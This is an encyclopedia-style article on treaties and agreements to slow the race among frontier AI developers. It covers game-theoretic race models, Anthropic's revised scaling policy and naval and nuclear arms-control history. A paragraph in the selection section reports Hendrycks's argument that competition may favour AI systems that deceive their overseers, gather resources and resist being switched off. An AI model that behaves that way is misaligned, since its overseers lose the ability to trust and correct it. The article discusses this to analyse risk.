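# International agreements to restrain competition among AI developers

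## AI developers, their rivalry and the idea of an agreement

In an international agreement to restrain competition among AI developers, states promise one another to limit how fast, or in what way, anyone under their jurisdiction builds the most capable AI systems. The purpose is to relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company may think that a new system needs another six months of testing but release it anyway because a competitor will not wait. A government may have the same worry about another government. As of early December 2026, no such binding agreement exists, though calls for a slowdown grew louder during the year. The idea is about two decades old, and the first people to write about it were considering machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

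Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The term in older texts is more often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in many different domains, including unfamiliar ones.

### The developers and the states behind them

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has no comparable group of three. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "rotating cast of dozens" there, and *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies catching up.

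Estimates of how far Chinese companies trail American ones differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. He points to American export controls on chips and to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures could be right, since a small difference in scores may take months to close. The Chinese companies also work with less compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI). American federal agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, but analysts cited by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, think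 this doesn't fully explain how they keep up. An agreement that excluded China would therefore leave the American companies with a rival close enough to worry them.

The companies compete most visibly for revenue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By the end of October 2026 it had reached about $81 billion, according to a company securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the "frontier scoreboard", puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion and rates the two companies about equal on model quality. Anthropic's filing also lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with about half due by the end of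 2030. A company with contracts like these needs its sales to keep growing, so even a short pause would be expensive.

They also compete for a small pool of researchers and for the prestige and market position that come with being first. Governments, by contrast, care about military advantage. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how a race between the United States and China might affect international stability, including whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance. According to the Associated Press in BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), both countries express concern about the risks but keep racing.

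### Three pressures and two games

Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to leave in place the firms, practices or AI systems that spread best, whatever anyone intended. For example, growers who planted firm tomatoes that survived long truck journeys sold more of them, and supermarket tomatoes lost flavour although no grower or shopper wanted that. The worry with AI is that the systems that win customers or gather resources fastest will be those with the fewest built-in ethical constraints. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions the argument that if many AGIs compete, those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values may prevail.

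Economic competition works through choices that people make knowingly. If two shops on a street both close on Sundays and one starts to open, the other loses customers and opens too. Soon both owners work seven days a week for roughly the trade they had before. Each knows what is happening but neither can stop it alone, which is one reason some countries have Sunday-closing laws. An AI company that shortens its safety testing because a rival has announced a launch date is in the same position as the second shopkeeper.

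In an arms race, rivals each add to their power because the others do, and none ends up safer. Families enter a small arms race when they buy heavier cars to survive collisions with other people's heavy cars. Rivals in an arms race act mainly out of fear of the other side's strength, much more than out of concern about lost sales. The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the armed forces might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that they would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

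Two simple games from game theory help to sort out what an agreement would have to do about all this. Imagine two developers, each of which can either hold back or race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the other one does: against a cautious rival it wins the prize, and against a racing rival it at least avoids defeat. So both race, and both end up with a result that they like less than mutual restraint. In the assurance game, each developer's favourite outcome is that both hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race. Here a cautious pair can stay cautious. A nervous pair can still talk itself into a race that neither wanted. (Formal models of AI races, such as the one in MIRI's *New Paper*, add that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger.)

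In an assurance game, an agreement on mutual restraint is self-enforcing because each party prefers to keep it if the others do. The parties mostly need good information about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, restraint requires penalties or rewards large enough to change whether racing is worthwhile. Which game the United States and China are in depends largely on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks a rushed superintelligence would probably escape everyone's control is in an assurance game, while one who thinks the risk is small and the winner's advantage permanent is in a prisoner's dilemma. These beliefs can change, which is perhaps a reason for hope.

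### What an agreement can look like

An agreement can slow the rise in AI capability without stopping development, an approach called pacing. Agreements also differ in how firmly they bind the parties.

The loosest form is a declaration. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in the launch of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites this as evidence of a growing international consensus. A declaration can record a shared view and make it embarrassing to abandon, but it creates no legal duty. An industry code is a set of rules that companies adopt for themselves, as American film studios did with age ratings. Companies can write one quickly, but they can also leave it when it starts to cost them money.

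A binding agreement creates legal obligations for states. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set ceilings on deployed weapons and let each side verify the other's compliance. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) describes verification as a means of giving both sides confidence that the limits hold. Some treaties also set up their own verification body. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of monitoring stations and a data centre, and it provides for on-site inspections. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), monitoring was by then good enough that a violator could not count on hiding any explosion large enough to threaten American security. Short-notice inspections, however, still depended on governments ratifying the treaty.

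Companies are not parties to treaties, so a treaty can bind OpenAI or DeepSeek only through national law. In some countries a treaty has legal force once the state ratifies it, while in others, including the United Kingdom, parliament has to pass an act first. In practice, a rule about AI would also need a regulator with the power to license developers, demand records and punish breaches. A company that broke the rule would be breaking its own country's law, and its government would have to answer to the other parties for allowing it. Non-binding arrangements can also work through national law. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, have no legal duty to one another, but their exporters are bound by national laws. The main weakness of this approach is that a government may pass the law and then enforce it leniently against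 its own leading developer.

For that reason, verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep to an agreement, has to cover work inside companies as well as governments. Compute is an obvious thing to check because it is physical, and developers can state the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One recurring difficulty is that AI is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, so an inspector cannot tell a harmless data centre from a dangerous one by looking at the building. Another is the transparency-security trade-off, in which the inspection that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if it were clear what was banned and they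 could verify compliance.

If checking fails, the danger is breakout, in which a party advances beyond the agreed limit, secretly or openly. The response window is the time the others have to act before that party's gain becomes decisive. It is fairly long with most weapons, but the earliest writing on the subject already expressed concern that it might be too short with AI.

### Early statements of the idea

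In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unguided competition might gradually eliminate the kinds of beings we care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a journal printed in 2006, he called the kind of order that could carry out such a policy a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a world government, or a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow once enough others do, which is close to a self-enforcing agreement. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent dangerous arms races and could halt unwanted evolution by deliberately changing which traits competition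 rewards.

He acknowledged that a bad singleton would face none of the checks that exist among separate states, which can overtake a state that goes bad, take in its emigrants or set it an example. He did not examine how rival states would negotiate the formation of a singleton, or whether a much smaller agreement, such as a treaty limiting one technology, could relieve selection pressure while leaving the states in place. His moral code spreads only if it is feasible enough to monitor and enforce compliance, and most of the later debate has been about that condition.

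*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined treaties. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems, faster than people can supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow development. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, as they thought it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the argument in more detail and concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

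The gain is larger for two reasons. First, a state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, but a state a few months behind in an intelligence explosion might be many generations of technology behind. Second, development is itself dangerous. An accident would threaten everyone, while only one party would get the benefits of being first, so each has a reason to take more risk than is good for everyone. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an agreement could prevent the race, leave time for stricter safety measures and share the benefits.

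They saw dual use, verification and breakout as the difficulties. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large special equipment. AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers across whole countries. Sanctions might also come too late, since a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion could be strong enough to ignore them. The point about sanctions still holds, but the point about hardware does not, at least at the frontier, where a single company now commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity. They also did not say exactly what a treaty should limit, or at what level.

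Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take over AI development, or at least work closely with companies, and feared that hostility between governments would encourage skimping on safety. He thought cooperation could slow everyone down and listed ways to get it: stronger international institutions, better treaties, research on verification, more trade, less nationalism and, in the long run, global governance. He did not say which would do the most or how a government would begin. He discussed the doubts more carefully, quoting the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found no case in which an agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. He also worried that talking about an AI arms race might help to start one, though on balance he thought the risk worth taking. His expectation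 about governments has not come true so far, as private companies still build the leading American models. He thought a race among a dozen private developers could be worse than one between governments, because compromise might be impossible.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey sorted the proposals that had accumulated by then. The most detailed proposal on regulation was Wilson's, for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate the research domestically or temporarily prohibit it. The survey also included Shulman's suggestion that AI systems could serve as inspectors, seeing everything but reporting only violations. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security if both sides could trust the system. Finally, the survey covered proposals to restrict hardware, including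 the observation that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories that are hard to hide.

Regulation faced several obstacles. A single state that refused to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody had a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so nobody could say precisely what a treaty would forbid. The public might take the matter seriously only after a startling achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", and there might then be less time left than arms negotiations usually take. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible scenarios, but they called the most effective approach "unclear". They rejected giving up the technology altogether because there was no precedent for abandoning one with such general uses. Their survey also discusses evolutionary pressures, but mainly for a future society of minds copied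 into computers, and separately from treaties. It does not address whether an agreement that calmed rival governments would affect selection among the AI systems themselves.

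## Which competitive pressures an agreement would have to counter

Developers may race out of fear, for gain, or under selection pressure, and a remedy for one of these can do nothing for another. One way to tell fear from gain is to ask what a developer would do if its main rival stopped and could prove it. If the developer would stop too, it was racing out of fear, and an agreement has to reassure it. If it would speed up to take the rival's customers, it was racing for gain, and only a penalty will deter it. Sometimes selection pressure makes the developer's motive nearly irrelevant, because a third company with fewer scruples can take the market from both.

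### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races.

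Now suppose they sign an agreement under which a developer caught racing loses 3. If inspectors catch a racer with probability p, the average penalty for racing is 3p, which exceeds the gain of 1 when p is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter racing. But this depends heavily on how much a developer gains by racing. If the gain were 5 instead of 1, a penalty of 3 would not deter racing even if detection were certain. The penalty also works only if the winner is still weak enough afterwards for someone to impose it.

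A shared risk of catastrophe changes the payoffs in the game. Suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 20. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 2 in every outcome where at least one of them races.

| What happens | Your payoff, no catastrophe | Your payoff, shared expected loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
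| You race, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 1 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

Holding back is now better against a cautious rival (3 against 2), but racing is still better against a racing rival (0 against −1). The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each developer's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. Holding back is better if the chance that the rival will do the same exceeds 1 divided by the expected loss, which is 50 percent for a loss of 2 and 10 percent for a loss of 10. Developers therefore need less trust in each other when both expect a greater loss from catastrophe.

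*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The model varies how far ahead one state is and how much winning is worth, and neither state is sure that superintelligence can be built. Racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it is somewhat less bad, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If it is less bad still, both race, and this happens most easily when they are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety can then decide who wins. In another case, a state with a comfortable lead pauses while the other races to overtake it.

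The United States and China are months apart, so they are close to the worst position in this model. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing. They cite open letters by scientists and polls such as a 2023 YouGov survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the model depends on what the two governments believe, and public polls are weak evidence of that.

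Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear does not help once a race is under way. In the last two rows of the table, where the rival races anyway, a developer chooses between −1 and 0. Both numbers include the shared loss of 2, so it does not affect the choice, and neither would a shared loss of 200. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers rationally deploy a system whose expected value is negative, and shows that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects smaller disasters to deter nobody, because the prize for coming first would be as large as before.

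The two papers disagree mainly about what each side assumes the other is doing. Tan treats the rival's racing as given, while an agreement is an attempt to change that expectation. Tan's cancellation is therefore a reason to reach an agreement before the race becomes a settled fact, and it doesn't show that an agreement would fail. The cancellation also holds only if the second racer adds no danger of its own. If two hurried projects are sufficiently more dangerous than one, holding back can be the better choice even when the rival races.

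Tan proposes two remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. The liability would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which no company could pay. Prize-sharing looks more practical. In the first version of the game, if a lone racer had to give 1.5 of its payoff of 4 to the developer it left behind, both would end up with 2.5. Each developer would then do better by holding back, whether its rival held back (3 against 2.5) or raced (2.5 against 2), even with catastrophe left out of the calculation.

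### What the race models add

Unlike the players in the two-choice game, real developers choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of that choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

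When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. This formula balances two effects of reducing safety slightly. The reduction raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction makes disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

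More information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams at full enmity again, but μ = 2, so that capability matters more relative to cutting corners, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

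Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals should merge projects, share discoveries and build trust, but their model assumes that teams cannot observe and respond to one another and that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the second assumption. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate that depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. With m = 1, a state that leads by 0.1 (a tenth of the distance between no safety and full safety) wins about 52 percent of the time. With m = 10 it wins 73 percent of the time, and with m = 50 almost always. When m is low, a small lead barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states gain little by cutting corners on safety and stay careful.

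Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above roughly m = 6 in the plotted case. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate rising decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well what a bomb would take, and they sacrificed caution for speed. AI has probably moved in the same direction, since developers can now predict much better than a decade ago how much they will gain from more compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each side invests less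 in safety, because it captures only part of the benefit of its own care. This result applies to AI because several companies release powerful systems in the same year, so those that lose the race still have many chances to cause harm.

The size of the gap between rivals also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this work, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Export controls that hold China back could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two governments are. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other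 discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but if the rewards of pre-eminence are high, it works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which two firms watch and respond to each other, each advancing until it decides to stop for good. Each prefers to continue whatever the other does when the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, but wants to stop if the other stops when the risk is high. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop at a point that can be calculated in advance. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival may never stop will stop first only if it is fairly confident that the rival will follow. Faster detection can make things worse for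 a while, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), is closer to the idea of pacing. Firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome among the strategies compared. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. At high risk, only pacing is stable, and the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up without a government forcing it to. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. It is harder when companies can hide their progress, because a firm can build up a lead before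 its rival notices.

Transparency raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but lowers it here because the information is different. A developer that knows how capable a rival is can judge whether a gamble would be worthwhile, while one that knows whether the rival is keeping to a limit can judge whether restraint is safe. For an arms race, an agreement should therefore provide as much information about compliance as possible and limit what it reveals about capabilities, which would also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. It need only cover the states and companies close enough to the frontier to fear one another, provided that each can see a violation in time to respond.

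### Selection among developers and among AI systems

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy the strategies of those doing well, rather than calculating what to do as developers in the previous models do. Successful strategies therefore spread. A hundred virtual developers meet in pairs and race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous step. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

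Suppose the prize is near and cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that does so risks losing its rewards to a setback. If the chance of a setback is above one third, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe than if everyone cut corners. However, safe habits spread by imitation only if that chance is above 78 percent. Two developers of the same type split the prize equally, while an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe one. Over one match against each type, an unsafe developer therefore collects three times as much as a safe one, before counting the speed advantage and the risk of a setback.

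Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk from unsafe practices is between 33 and 78 percent, because developers otherwise drift into those practices and all end up worse off. Above 78 percent, developers are careful anyway, so regulation changes nothing. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm because it delays benefits that are worth the risk. If the prize is a long way off, safe developers mostly do well without regulation, and encouraging risk-taking would even raise welfare under some conditions.

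Putting Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent into this model would not justify governments leaving superintelligence alone, because the model counts only the racers' welfare. It defines welfare as their average payoff, and the worst that can happen to a racer is losing what it has gained. Counting people outside the race would lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help, probably by a great deal if the setback could be human extinction. The model's useful finding is the gap between the two thresholds, which means that a practice can take over even when it is bad for every developer.

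Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems themselves undergo selection. Evolution needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI has all three, since developers build many models, base new ones on old ones and keep the ones that succeed. Competition also pushes companies and armies to hand over more decisions to AI, because waiting for a human to approve each step slows them down. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread under these conditions to include ones that deceive their overseers, gather resources and are hard to switch off, even if nobody intends this.

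An obvious objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people can select for good traits. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which puppies to keep, and companies that buy AI systems likewise want reliable ones. The objection is strong where buyers can see the trait they are choosing. It is weaker for honesty, since a system that only appears honest can pass the same tests as one that is. It also assumes that companies are free to reject an untrustworthy but effective system, and a company that would go under if it rejected one has less freedom than a dog breeder. Still, Hendrycks argues mainly from general principles, and researchers could try to measure how strongly the market selects for such traits.

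*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how competition could slowly leave people with little influence over economies and governments, even if no AI system deceives anyone. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, that dependence weakens. A firm that keeps people in expensive jobs loses to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on slow human decisions falls behind its neighbours, so each step towards relying on AI looks sensible.

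People who own obedient AI systems and have something to bargain with could keep their influence by using those systems to follow politics, negotiate and defend their interests. But a state that can fund itself from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to everyone else, much as some oil-rich states have little need of their citizens' taxes.

Selection is the hardest pressure for an agreement to relieve. The agreement would have to cover nearly every country and industry, because selection would continue in any left out, and whatever did best there could spread to the rest. It would also have to last, because although a two-year pause would give people time to prepare, the market would reward the same traits as before once it ended. Alternatively, an agreement could change which traits succeed, for example by licensing only systems that pass a reliable test of trustworthiness,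 but this too would have to apply almost everywhere. A treaty between the United States and China that capped the size of training runs might ease the arms race but do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since companies could go on replacing people with the models they already had.

### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's change of policy

To relieve economic competition, an agreement has to cover only the companies that could take one another's customers, and its costs have to fall on them about equally. Applying the same rule to every company may not spread the costs equally. A six-month pause would hurt a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments and little income outside AI far more than it would hurt Google, which could rely on advertising revenue. The pause would also favor whichever company was ahead when it began.

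Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for judging how strong competitive pressure is. The policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It attributes the change to a collective action problem in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others went ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made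 no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place. Williams and Freund (2026) mention another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*: a company that must pause when it declares a dangerous capability has an incentive not to declare it.

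They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Since the second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new version keeps the safeguards already in place but moves protection against theft by states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

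Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter on that post objected that a company is not committed to anything if it can change its commitments whenever it likes, and another said that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently in May 2026.

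The episode is suggestive but limited evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared pausing while careless rivals went ahead, a situation that it wrote had "not yet arisen". A company also has an interest in describing a profitable decision as a collective action problem. Williams and Freund think that the problem is real, but add that a company that believes this should be pressing harder for regulation.

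The new commitments are perhaps more informative than the one that Anthropic dropped. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay its own work until it matches them. It will also delay as needed if it has a clear lead. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, and the commitment to delay when ahead resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The company lacks evidence about its rivals, which an agreement with inspections could supply. It might not act on such evidence, however, since it dropped its last promise.

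The policy was also meant to make companies compete on safety, in a "race to the top". This partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have one. Some companies also introduced filters to block help with biological weapons, and the frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company could take these measures even if its rivals did not. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and it does not promise to delay a release to do so.

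Customers will pay for a system that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, because they would suffer the damage themselves. They have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a pandemic, most of whose victims would be other people. Companies will therefore probably compete on safety measures that are cheap and visible, and an agreement is needed for the expensive ones, above all delay.

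### How much of the race is talk

A more basic objection is that the race exists partly because people keep saying there is one. Citing a foreign rival is a convenient way to argue against regulation. Roussel and colleagues report a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to an Alibaba plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The encyclopaedia entry *AI race* notes that leaders who present AI as a winner-take-all contest may be making cooperation harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

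The missile race of the 1950s shows what talk can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who tell this story, warn against giving in to hype about rapid progress when it is not well founded. (The hype that they had in mind was about language models, and that example has aged badly.)

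A false belief can start a real race, as it did with missiles, but such a race is easier to remedy. If American and Chinese leaders are each mistaken about how fast the other is moving, or how much the winner would gain, shared assessments might slow them down before anyone negotiates a limit. The commercial rivalry is harder to attribute to false beliefs, since the companies' revenues and computing contracts don't depend on what anyone says in speeches.

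Even developers who know that their rivals are behind might not slow down. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg observed that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had momentum that didn't depend on competition with Germany. Anthropic's promise to slow down if it is clearly ahead would test whether AI developers are different, but there has been little opportunity for that test because OpenAI is about level with it.

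## What arms treaties achieved and why they are rare

Governments have tried to restrain arms races by treaty for more than a century, with widely varying results. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, while the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history despite being a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Arms treaties are also rare compared with arms races, and political scientists disagree about why.

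### Battleships between the wars

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships that they could barely afford. In 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the naval powers to Washington and opened the conference by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, many of them still under construction. They agreed to most of his proposal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years and to limit the size of any new one to 35,000 tons.

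Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. In return for Japan's agreement to the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the limits on ships and bases as an attempt to make defence easier than attack, and the ratio as a way for the United States and Britain to gain an advantage over Japan.

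The treaty did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, and some navies did exceed the limits, but the Admiralty thought that small excesses hardly mattered.

The battleship race stopped for over a decade, and navies competed in cruisers instead. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not the number of cruisers, so the naval powers built many ships of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one for Britain, the United States and Japan, but Japan's government was by then losing control of its armed forces, whose leaders resented the lower ratio set for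 Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began to build the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented the United Nations with a plan for his country, the only one with nuclear weapons, to give them up. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once this system was working, the United States would dispose of the roughly ten bombs it then had.

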